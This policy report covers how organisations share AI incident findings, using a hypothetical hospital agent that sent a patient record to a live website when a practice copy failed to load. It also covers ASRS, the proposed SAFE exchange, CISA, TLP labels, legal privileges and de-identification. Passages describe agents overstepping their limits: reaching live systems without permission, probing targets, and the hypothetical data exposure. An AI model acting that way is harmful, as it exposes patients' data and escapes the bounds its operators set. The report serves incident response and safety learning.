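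Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The Future of Life Institute (2025) judged it unclear how members implement and use the agreement. The progress update added kinds of material but didn't give the number of reports, delivery times or any case in which a warning prevented an incident. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent and how many led to a fix, without revealing their contents.

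The agreement would probably do little for D's hospitals. An agent that sends one record to the wrong website has a flaw in its intended function, but that flaw hardly threatens national security. Hospitals cannot join the exchange, and the planned pilot will not start with them.

Hospitals have a more accessible option in information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies that pass warnings among organisations in one sector. Health-ISAC does this for healthcare and has members outside the United States. ISACs mainly deal with attacks by outsiders, and nobody attacked D's agent, so G should ask whether Health-ISAC would circulate such a finding. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC dedicated to AI. *AI Security Priorities* still lists dedicated channels for sharing AI incidents as something industry and government need to build, so organisations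 should confirm that an AI-ISAC accepts reports before including it in a response plan.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

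The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim call the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. They add that a regulator may not want reports that reflect badly on its own work.

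A report passes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what happened. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report and look for hazards that need immediate attention.
3. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. This is possible because reports are confidential and not anonymous: NASA knows who wrote them until the analysis is finished.
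4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of filing. Staff remove the names of people and companies and make dates and other revealing details less precise.
5. Analysts classify selected reports and add them to a database that anyone can search.
6. If a hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin called *CALLBACK*.

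NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. It has to persuade them with the evidence in the reports.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported. Another radio call blocked part of a controller's message telling him to stay out of restricted airspace, so he thought he had permission to enter. He flew through a corner of it, and nothing happened. No accident investigator would have looked into it, but the same wording could have confused another pilot in heavier traffic.

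Accascina also gained some protection by filing promptly. Under Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

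The waiver has limits. The FAA can still record a violation, and the waiver does not bind employers or courts. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also protects individuals, whereas most organisations that would report AI incidents are companies. A company such as D has no pilot's licence that could be suspended, so an AI scheme would have to offer companies some other benefit.

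ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. These reports can show that a hazard exists and how people run into it. The number of reports about a hazard gives a minimum for how often it occurs, but not the true rate, because people choose what to report and the waiver encourages them to report rule violations in particular. If reports about a runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or more pilots may be reporting it after reading about it in *CALLBACK*. No one can say how much of the fall in accidents since 1976 is due to ASRS, because aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period.

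A further obstacle to copying ASRS is that outsiders are less likely to detect AI failures. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report, while the public learns of AI failures mostly when developers choose to disclose them. This also weakens the incentive to report, because a pilot values the waiver when somebody else may have noticed the violation, whereas a developer that alone holds the logs may reasonably expect that nobody will find out. Accascina replied that a common system of record would still be better than none. He is probably right, but a scheme for AI would work better if someone other than the developer could detect incidents.

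### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

Technology companies have proposed a similar intermediary for AI. Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs it. On 4 August, alliance members published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the contributors.

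The draft would require members to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a clause that would apply directly to G: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member who believed that the agent was working in a simulation would still have to report.

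The timetable below combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive took from the draft.

| Time allowed | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
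| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the team modelled SAFE on ASRS, and he compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. ASRS works mainly from people's own accounts, while investigators use flight recorders to study accidents, which the ASRS waiver does not cover. SAFE would ask for both candid accounts and detailed logs, which would give analysts much better evidence but also give a company's lawyers more reason to object.

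The draft contains no safe harbour (a rule that shields companies from legal consequences when they report). Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. Supporting a proposal is easy, though, and companies' willingness to share will only become clear when one has an embarrassing incident to report.

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation says it could publish reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations and policies that software can read. D's list of approved addresses could circulate as one of these policies, which another hospital could load into its own filter and test. Some alliance members already publish related tools. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* mentions Nvidia's OpenShell,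 which restricts what an agent can reach, and Microsoft's RAMPART, which helps testers turn incident findings into repeatable checks.

The drafters invite developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. They want governance to be independent, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

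Accascina objects in CircleID that this leaves out the equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the outcome. He wants international institutions to help define categories and distribute lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants countries far from the main AI markets to join the pilot, because its categories and working habits will be hard to change later. He would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons from them. He says exceptions should be narrow, documented and time-limited, and the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. SAFE should adopt this rule, because the hospitals that most need a lesson may never become members.

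SAFE still seems to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. GitLab, which makes software for developers, announced on 19 October that it had joined the alliance, but GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) does not mention SAFE. An organisation that has an incident in December 2026 cannot count on being able to report it to SAFE.

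The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Dell. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He also acknowledged that some members would ask whether sharing was good for their business.

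The absence of those four companies matters more than the length of the queue because they develop many of the models that other firms' agents use. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those three companies also plan a separate safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. If these groups don't exchange findings, a failure that appears once in each group will look like several isolated events.

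### A government exchange that lost its participants

An official exchange can lose participants even when it has legal backing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. The free programme lets computers exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, within minutes. A 2015 law protects companies that share these indicators from certain lawsuits.

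In September 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of shared indicators by 93%. One federal agency, previously a major contributor, stopped sharing because of security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An earlier review by the same office found that many indicators came without enough context for recipients to act on them.

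CISA has since been working on a successor platform. The 2015 law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, initially for less than three months.

Participation in CISA's exchange collapsed while the legal protection was still in force, so an AI exchange will need more than a safe harbour. A pilot who writes to NASA gets the waiver and a bulletin worth reading in return. A company that sent CISA a list of addresses often got back another list with little explanation. The numbers also show that when an exchange relies on a few large contributors, most of its data can disappear when one of them leaves. An AI exchange with only a handful of major developers would have the same weakness.

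### Reporting to governments, and between them

In the United States, the main official recipients of voluntary AI incident reports are the NIST and NSA centres named in the federal practices. A government body can compare reports from different industries and contact organisations that would ignore a competitor. The sender has to prepare the report and accept that officials may pass it on, and it may hear nothing back for months. The public and foreign organisations may never see what the agency learned.

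As with ASRS, it matters whether the recipient can punish the sender. Wei and Heim describe the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate. It lets outside parties join its investigations, and companies cooperate partly because they gain access to the findings. NIST does not regulate either, which should make D more willing to write to it. G may have other reservations about sending a German hospital's information to a centre inside a US intelligence agency.

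A network of government AI institutes has existed since November 2024, with members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. It has worked mainly on methods for testing models and is not set up to receive companies' incident reports. Individual institutes can still be useful because they find problems themselves. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported harmful activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

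Governments also need ways to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel connects the two governments, so a company or hospital would have to go through its own authorities to use it.

Such channels need a rule for which incidents to send. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that officials apply in sequence. Officials first check whether AI contributed to the event and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to international coordination, even if nobody has yet been harmed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss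 of control over an AI system.

For other events, officials look for earlier incidents with the same cause and assess them as a group. They consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Finally, they consider whether a near miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. They then assign the incident to one of three classes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international action is needed.

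Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. Two led to an alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. This was a modest test, because the team applied its own criteria to a small set of cases it had chosen.

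The test is more useful for showing gaps in existing laws. Reporting duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly begin only once harm is confirmed, but developers often can't see the harm because it happens outside their systems. Both laws also treat each incident separately. Gomez and colleagues cite the sexualised deepfakes that people made with the Grok chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rank as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. EU banking rules, by contrast, require firms to combine computer incidents that share a cause.

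Some harms have no clear beginning, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users. An alarm triggered by any harm would sound constantly, but one triggered only by separate events would miss these harms entirely. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate or severity changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would need to agree on what to count, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.

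Under these criteria, governments would not need to coordinate over the stray submission in Germany, because it exposed one record and did not cross a border. The blocked attempt in California was the same failure in another country, so the two incidents together would probably merit an alert.

### Publishing

Publication is the only route that reaches people a company has never heard of, such as a small clinic that uses a similar agent from another developer. The company can publish within a day, but customers, regulators, opponents in court and attackers all see the same text, and the company cannot take it back. It should tell victims before it publishes, because a hospital that learns of its own data breach from the news has lost time it needed to respond.

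Attackers could exploit D's finding. If D announces that its agent looks for a working form when the practice copy fails to load, a criminal could set up a fake form, make the practice copy unavailable and wait for the agent to send patient records. D should therefore give its customers the network filter before it publishes the details. Wei and Heim argue that sharing security vulnerabilities is risky, whereas sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. D's finding is both a vulnerability and a hazard, so when to publish matters more than whether to publish.

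Public databases keep incidents visible after news coverage ends. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors filter submissions before publication. The AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database are similar projects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports.

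These databases are free to read and good at showing what kinds of harm have occurred. They are weaker on causes, because journalists and outside contributors rarely have the logs. Wei and Heim found that the databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They contrast this with a US programme on dam failures, which draws on material from federal agencies, engineers and private collections. An incident database becomes more useful when the people who investigate failures contribute to it.

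Databases that depend on news also omit most near misses. As Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. The databases will therefore omit C's blocked request unless C submits its own account.

### Routes for the hypothetical case

The table matches each purpose to a route.

| What the sender needs | Route | Main drawback | In the hypothetical case |
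|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to limit the harm today | Direct notice | Misses everyone the sender doesn't know | G asks the health authority to delete the record; D warns all its customers and the model's developer |
| Expert help with details that could assist attackers | Closed industry group | Excludes non-members, often including customers | The model's developer tells the Frontier Model Forum if it is a member and the case fits the agreement; G asks Health-ISAC |
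| A comparison of candid reports from many organisations | Independent intermediary | SAFE is still a draft and offers no legal protection | D and C keep records that they could submit later |
| A warning across industries or countries | Government body | Officials may pass the report on or never reply | D and C write to the NIST and NSA centres; G asks a German authority whether to alert other countries |
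| To reach unknown users of similar systems | Publication | The sender cannot take it back | D publishes after its customers have installed the filter |

D should send its first warning to customers before it knows why the agent failed. The warning can say that the agent may submit forms to live websites, and recommend that hospitals block unapproved addresses until further notice. C can reply that its filter stopped the same attempt, which would help D more than anything the public databases are likely to contain. Neither message has to include the patient's record. If D later wants the full logs from both hospitals, D and the hospitals should first agree on who may see the logs and what those people may do with them.

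## Setting the legal terms of the exchange

An exchange agreement is a contract that sets what recipients may do with incident information. D's first warning can go out without one, but the parties should sign before anyone sends logs or detailed analyses, because the sender has little bargaining power once the recipient has them.

### What the contract has to settle

The agreement should list the permitted uses. For D, G and C, these are finding the cause of the failure, testing a fix and warning other users of the same agent. A purpose as loose as "improving safety" could let D train its next model on the hospitals' logs, so a hospital that objects should rule this out explicitly.

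The onward-sharing clause names who may receive the material and requires the source's consent for anyone else. Contract drafters easily forget cloud providers, insurers and outside lawyers, who may all need a copy.

The agreement needs an end date for keeping incident records, but deleting them too soon can destroy evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's logging rules set a minimum of six months, which may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up in small steps. Recipients can delete their copies earlier if the source keeps the originals. Everyone has to stop deleting records once a lawsuit or investigation looks likely, whatever the agreement says.

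D may also discover that its first explanation was wrong. Recipients should keep a list of whom they have told, because D can't correct the record without it. Withdrawing a document is harder, because the source can stop further use and sharing but can't make people forget what they read. A hospital that has already installed a filter shouldn't have to remove it.

Trade secrets will take up most of the negotiation. A full description of an agent may include its code, permissions, memory, tools and links to other agents (Pustozerova et al.). US and EU law protect a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so D could lose that protection by sending its configuration without confidentiality terms. D should mark which parts are secret, but it must not mark the failure itself, because C could not then warn its own staff.

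The parties can also promise not to use one another's reports as evidence in disputes between them. The promise doesn't bind regulators or the patient whose record went astray. The promise should cover only documents written for the exchange. If G also gave up the right to use its own logs against D, it could lose its claim for damages and get only an explanation in return. D's fix needs less protection, because US federal courts already stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, though they may admit evidence of the repair for other purposes.

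If a court or authority demands the shared material, the recipient should promptly tell the source, unless the law forbids it, so that the source can object. The recipient should hand over only what the demand covers and ask for confidential treatment. No clause should delay a mandatory report or stop an employee from reporting a suspected offence.

### Traffic Light Protocol labels

Security teams mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and a stricter variant of one of them, AMBER+STRICT. According to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), version 2.0 added this variant and renamed the WHITE label CLEAR.

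| Label | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people taking part in the exchange | D describes a weakness that attackers could still exploit, on a call with both hospitals' security leads |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | C sends D an extract from its filter log |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients | The model's developer warns D, which may tell the hospitals |
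| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not the public | G sends the finding to Health-ISAC's members |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | D publishes an advisory |

CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its label allows. The labels are quick to apply, and people in different countries understand them without a lawyer. They don't cover retention, permitted uses or trade secrets, so they can supplement a contract but not replace it.

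A label also doesn't override a legal demand. It is an instruction from the source to the recipient, but a court's power to demand documents comes from law, and the source and recipient can't remove that power by agreement. If a German prosecutor seizes a RED document from G, the hospital can cite the label to request confidential handling, but not to refuse to hand the document over. Freedom-of-information laws apply regardless of the label, which matters if G is a public hospital.

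### The privilege for patient-safety work

Keeping a report out of court requires a legal privilege, and most countries create few of these. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 provides one for healthcare. Under the Act, a hospital sets up an internal process for collecting and analysing safety information and sends reports to a patient safety organisation, an intermediary listed by the federal health department.

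The Act calls the protected material "patient safety work product". It includes reports that the hospital prepares for and sends to the intermediary, the intermediary's own analyses, and the deliberations within the hospital's process. Opponents in a civil suit can't obtain this material through discovery or use it as evidence. It is exempt from public-records requests, and licensing boards can't use it to discipline a doctor. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge may release the material for a criminal trial after examining it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

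Medical records, billing information, other original records and anything else that exists separately from the safety process are not privileged. Sending a copy to a patient safety organisation doesn't change the status of the original. Otherwise a hospital could hide evidence of an injury by sending it there. A patient can still use the records to prove what happened, and hire an expert to interpret them, but does not get the hospital's frank opinion of its own mistakes. Under the health department's 2016 guidance, records that a hospital creates to meet another legal duty are not privileged either.

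C's filter log of the blocked request is an original record and stays open to discovery. The analysis that C's staff write for a patient safety organisation can be privileged if it could improve patient safety or the quality of care. D is not a healthcare provider, so sending its own analysis to the same organisation would not by itself make that analysis privileged.

### When the privilege failed in Florida

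In November 2004, about four in five Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to see a hospital's records of "adverse medical incidents", including incidents that harmed other patients. Congress passed the federal Act the next year. The two laws came into conflict in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*.

Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a hospital in Jacksonville. Her family sued for malpractice and requested the hospital's records of adverse incidents. The hospital handed over some documents but withheld internal incident reports that it had put into its patient-safety process. The trial court ordered it to produce the reports, but in 2015 a state appeals court sided with the hospital, holding that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7.

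The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2017. Florida law already required hospitals to create and keep such reports, so the court held that they were not patient safety work product and that the federal Act did not override the patients' right. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Florida interpreted the privilege more broadly. It held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document can qualify even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes. State and federal judges may therefore disagree about whether a Florida hospital's document is privileged.

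Those judges were interpreting the same federal statute, but a court abroad may have no reason to consider it. Suppose C sends its privileged analysis to G. A German court or data protection authority would apply German and EU law, and the American Act does not oblige it to respect the privilege. C might also have broken the Act's confidentiality rules, which allow identifiable work product to go only to certain recipients. C may share the analysis if it removes the identities first, but then the privilege ends.

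American courts can also demand evidence. Under the US Supreme Court's 1987 ruling in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, they can order a company before them to produce documents it holds abroad, even if foreign law forbids disclosure, after weighing the other country's interests. A foreign litigant can also ask a US federal court to obtain evidence from D in California, although the statute governing such requests protects privileged material.

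A document is therefore only as well protected as its least protected copy. C should keep its candid analysis in its own safety process and write a separate, factual finding for G and D that it would be willing to have read out in court.

### Protecting the people who report

EU Regulation 376/2014, on civil aviation, focuses on the people who file or appear in reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others must report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours, and they may also report other concerns. Their employers may not penalise them for what they report. National authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from a report, though national criminal law can override this. Authorities and companies may use the information only for aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability.

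The employment protection has two exceptions, wilful misconduct and what is in essence gross negligence. The regulation describes the second as a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care. The failure must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. A mechanic who forgets to tighten a bolt and reports it would normally keep the protection, but one who signs off a repair that nobody did would probably lose it.

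The regulation also requires aviation authorities and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information. An intermediary for AI incidents should seek a similar agreement with prosecutors before its first serious case, when nobody has a particular defendant in mind.

No comparable EU regulation covers G's staff when an administrative agent fails. G can put the same rule into its staff policy, so that a nurse who admits she gave the agent the wrong permissions isn't disciplined for an honest mistake. D can promise its engineers the same, though neither promise would bind a prosecutor.

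### The 2015 cyber-sharing Act

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies and individuals that contribute to CISA's indicator exchange. It allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. If a private organisation followed the Act's rules, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it over such sharing.

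Material that a company shares with the government is exempt from public-records requests, and the company keeps its trade-secret rights and any existing privilege. Regulators may not use the material to take enforcement action against lawful activity, but the U.S. Code lets the government use it to prosecute some crimes, including fraud and espionage. The Act does not change contracts or mandatory reporting duties, and it does not require a company that receives a warning to act on it or warn anyone else.

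When a company shares information with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. The NIST and NSA centres that take voluntary AI reports are not part of that department, so an email from D to either centre may not be protected. D should ask about this before writing to them.

Congress has renewed the Act only for short periods since it lapsed in September 2025. A February 2026 law restored it retroactively until the end of September 2026, as Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports. A stopgap funding bill then extended it through 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Act will expire after that date unless Congress renews it again.

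The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants the renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. If the Act lapses, companies may continue to share, but Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* notes that the Act's protections don't cover exchanges after the expiry date. The parties should record the date of every transfer and write a contract that works without the Act.

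Many AI failures fall outside the Act even while it is in force. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, so it seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a hiring model that discriminates.

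D's agent is a borderline case. It exposed a confidential record, but through an ordinary public form and without breaching any security control at G. D could argue that the missing network restriction was a "security vulnerability", and that the disclosure meets the Act's definition of an incident, which covers events that put the confidentiality of information at risk without lawful authority. Both arguments are reasonable, but D would be taking a risk if it relied on them to share sensitive material.

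Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but that alone would not extend the protection to failures that threaten no system or data.

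### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law becomes relevant when D tells other developers what it has learned. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements between companies that restrict competition. An exchange of information can support such an agreement, and under EU law the exchange can itself be the infringement. The riskiest subjects are current or future prices, costs, output, customers and business plans. Wei and Heim say policymakers should clarify how competition law treats safety information.

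In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, because threat information is usually technical and differs from information about prices or business plans. They would weigh an exchange's likely benefits against any harm to competition. Neither agency appears to have withdrawn the statement, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, on which the statement partly relied. The statement also doesn't bind courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses.

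The 2015 Act goes further and exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from competition law. The exemption has the same limits as the rest of the Act, so it may not cover an AI failure unrelated to security. The Act also does not permit boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors contain no general exemption for safety information. They treat exchanges about future prices, and about future product features that matter to customers, as among the most serious. A single meeting can be enough for an infringement. One-sided disclosure can also be enough, because a company that receives a rival's plans without objecting may share responsibility. Passing the information through an intermediary doesn't remove the risk, though an independent body that aggregates the data can reduce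 it. Old or genuinely public information carries less risk.

D can tell a rival that its agent looks for a live form when the practice copy fails to load, name the affected versions and describe the filter that stopped it. This information helps the rival protect its own customers and would be hard to use to raise prices. But if D and the rival agree not to release a new agent before March, they are limiting what customers can buy, and a sincere concern about safety doesn't make the agreement lawful.

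Agreeing on when to publish a flaw is less troubling. Security teams often do this when a flaw affects several products, so that each company can repair its own first. D can do the same if the discussion covers only the warning and the repair. Developers who believe that a launch should wait can each decide separately to delay their own, or ask a government to require a delay. The Department of Justice gives written views on proposed conduct at a company's request.

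### The case for safe harbours, and against

A safe harbour might make all these documents more candid. In 2001 a Danish law gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment for reporting, and the country's air traffic controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

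The recent uncertainty over the 2015 Act suggests a smaller effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although doubts about the Act may have discouraged newcomers. This is weak evidence, because Congress renewed the Act retroactively, but established groups evidently don't stop sharing as soon as their legal protection becomes uncertain.

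The objection to immunity is that it can reward negligence. A developer that had ignored a defect for months could gain immunity by reporting it the day before a customer sued. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used broad court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. They also cite a study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. Companies probably became more careful because an enforcer was watching. A safe harbour that removed this pressure could lead to more reports but also more incidents.

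Victims could also lose evidence, and this danger is greater with AI than in medicine. An independent doctor can usually judge a treatment from the patient's chart, but few outsiders can work out from a log why D's agent acted as it did. Only D may be able to run the same version again. If the law protected D's analysis and D also withheld access to the agent, the patient at G might never be able to prove fault.

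The best compromise is to protect the analysis and leave the facts open, as the patient-safety Act does. For AI, the open facts should include the original logs, and the victim's expert should have supervised access to the system. Companies should get the protection only if they report promptly, tell the people affected and preserve the evidence. They should not get it for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, or for a failure they had ignored a warning about.

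Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November 2026 that would keep learning from incidents separate from liability in another way. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would create a board to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents. The board would have no enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, leaving that to the courts.

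### Draft terms for D, G and C

The three parties could start from these terms and have lawyers in both countries check them.

1. The parties may use shared material to find the cause of the failure, test fixes and warn other users of the agent. D may not train models on it.
2. Each party removes personal data before sending anything, by a method that an annex describes.
3. Every document carries a TLP label, and recipients treat an unlabelled document as AMBER+STRICT. D may pass the finding to its other customers and to the model's developer, but may not name either hospital.
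4. Recipients delete raw logs after 12 months, or earlier if the source asks, unless a lawsuit or investigation looks likely. Each source preserves its own originals for as long as someone could bring a claim over the incident and the law allows.
5. A party that finds an error tells every recipient within two working days, and recipients tell everyone they informed. After a withdrawal, recipients stop using and sharing the document but may keep any safety measure they based on it.
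6. D marks its trade secrets. The existence of the failure, the conditions that produce it and the ways to prevent it are never trade secrets under this agreement.
7. In a dispute between the parties, nobody uses a report that another party wrote for the exchange as evidence against that party. This does not apply to original records, or to deliberate or grossly negligent conduct.
8. A party that receives a legal demand for another's material tells that party within one working day, unless the law forbids it, and discloses only what the demand requires.
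9. Nobody uses the exchange to share prices, customer terms or release plans.
10. Nothing here obliges a party to adopt a fix, delays a mandatory report, or stops anyone from alerting an authority or a person at risk.

D's lawyers will probably resist the sixth term, because a customer could use it to describe the failure to a competitor. The hospitals should insist on it, since they can't protect patients from a failure they aren't allowed to describe. The seventh term gives D something valuable in return, but the patient at G has not signed the agreement and can still sue both D and the hospital. Anyone writing a report for the exchange should assume that the patient's lawyer may read it.

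## Removing private data before sharing

The draft agreement for D, G and C leaves the method for removing personal data to an annex. De-identification means removing or altering data so that nobody can readily tell which people or organisations they describe. The annex could set out seven steps:

1. Write down what the recipient needs to learn. C needs to know what the agent did, under which conditions, and what would have stopped it.
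2. Copy only the material that answers those questions into a new file. Cutting down a full log is riskier, because anything the editor overlooks stays in.
3. Replace the remaining identifiers with random codes. Store the list that links codes to names separately, or destroy it.
4. Make dates and places less precise. A quarter can replace a day, and a country can replace a town. If the order of events matters, give the intervals between them.
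5. Have a person read all the free text. Software finds phone numbers, but it may miss "the mayor's wife".
6. Ask someone who didn't prepare the record to work out whom it describes, using the press, search engines and whatever the recipient already holds.
7. Choose the form of release, such as a written record, a table, statistics or supervised access to the original log.

The codes have to be random. A common shortcut is to use a hash, a fixed public formula that turns each patient number into a meaningless-looking string. But the permanent part of a German health insurance number is one letter and nine digits, and the last digit is a check digit calculated from the other characters, so there are only 2.6 billion possible numbers. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes and find the one that produces the patient's code.

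### Why agent logs are hard to clean

Private data is harder to remove from an agent's log than from a hospital database, because the database keeps names and diagnoses in separate columns that an editor can delete, while the log mixes everything in the order it happened. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that investigators keep the agent's messages, memory, reasoning text, tool use and any outside documents it retrieved. At G, that could include the instruction a nurse typed, the patient's record, and a family doctor's letter that the agent opened to look for a missing detail. The letter may mention the illness of a relative who had nothing to do with the incident.

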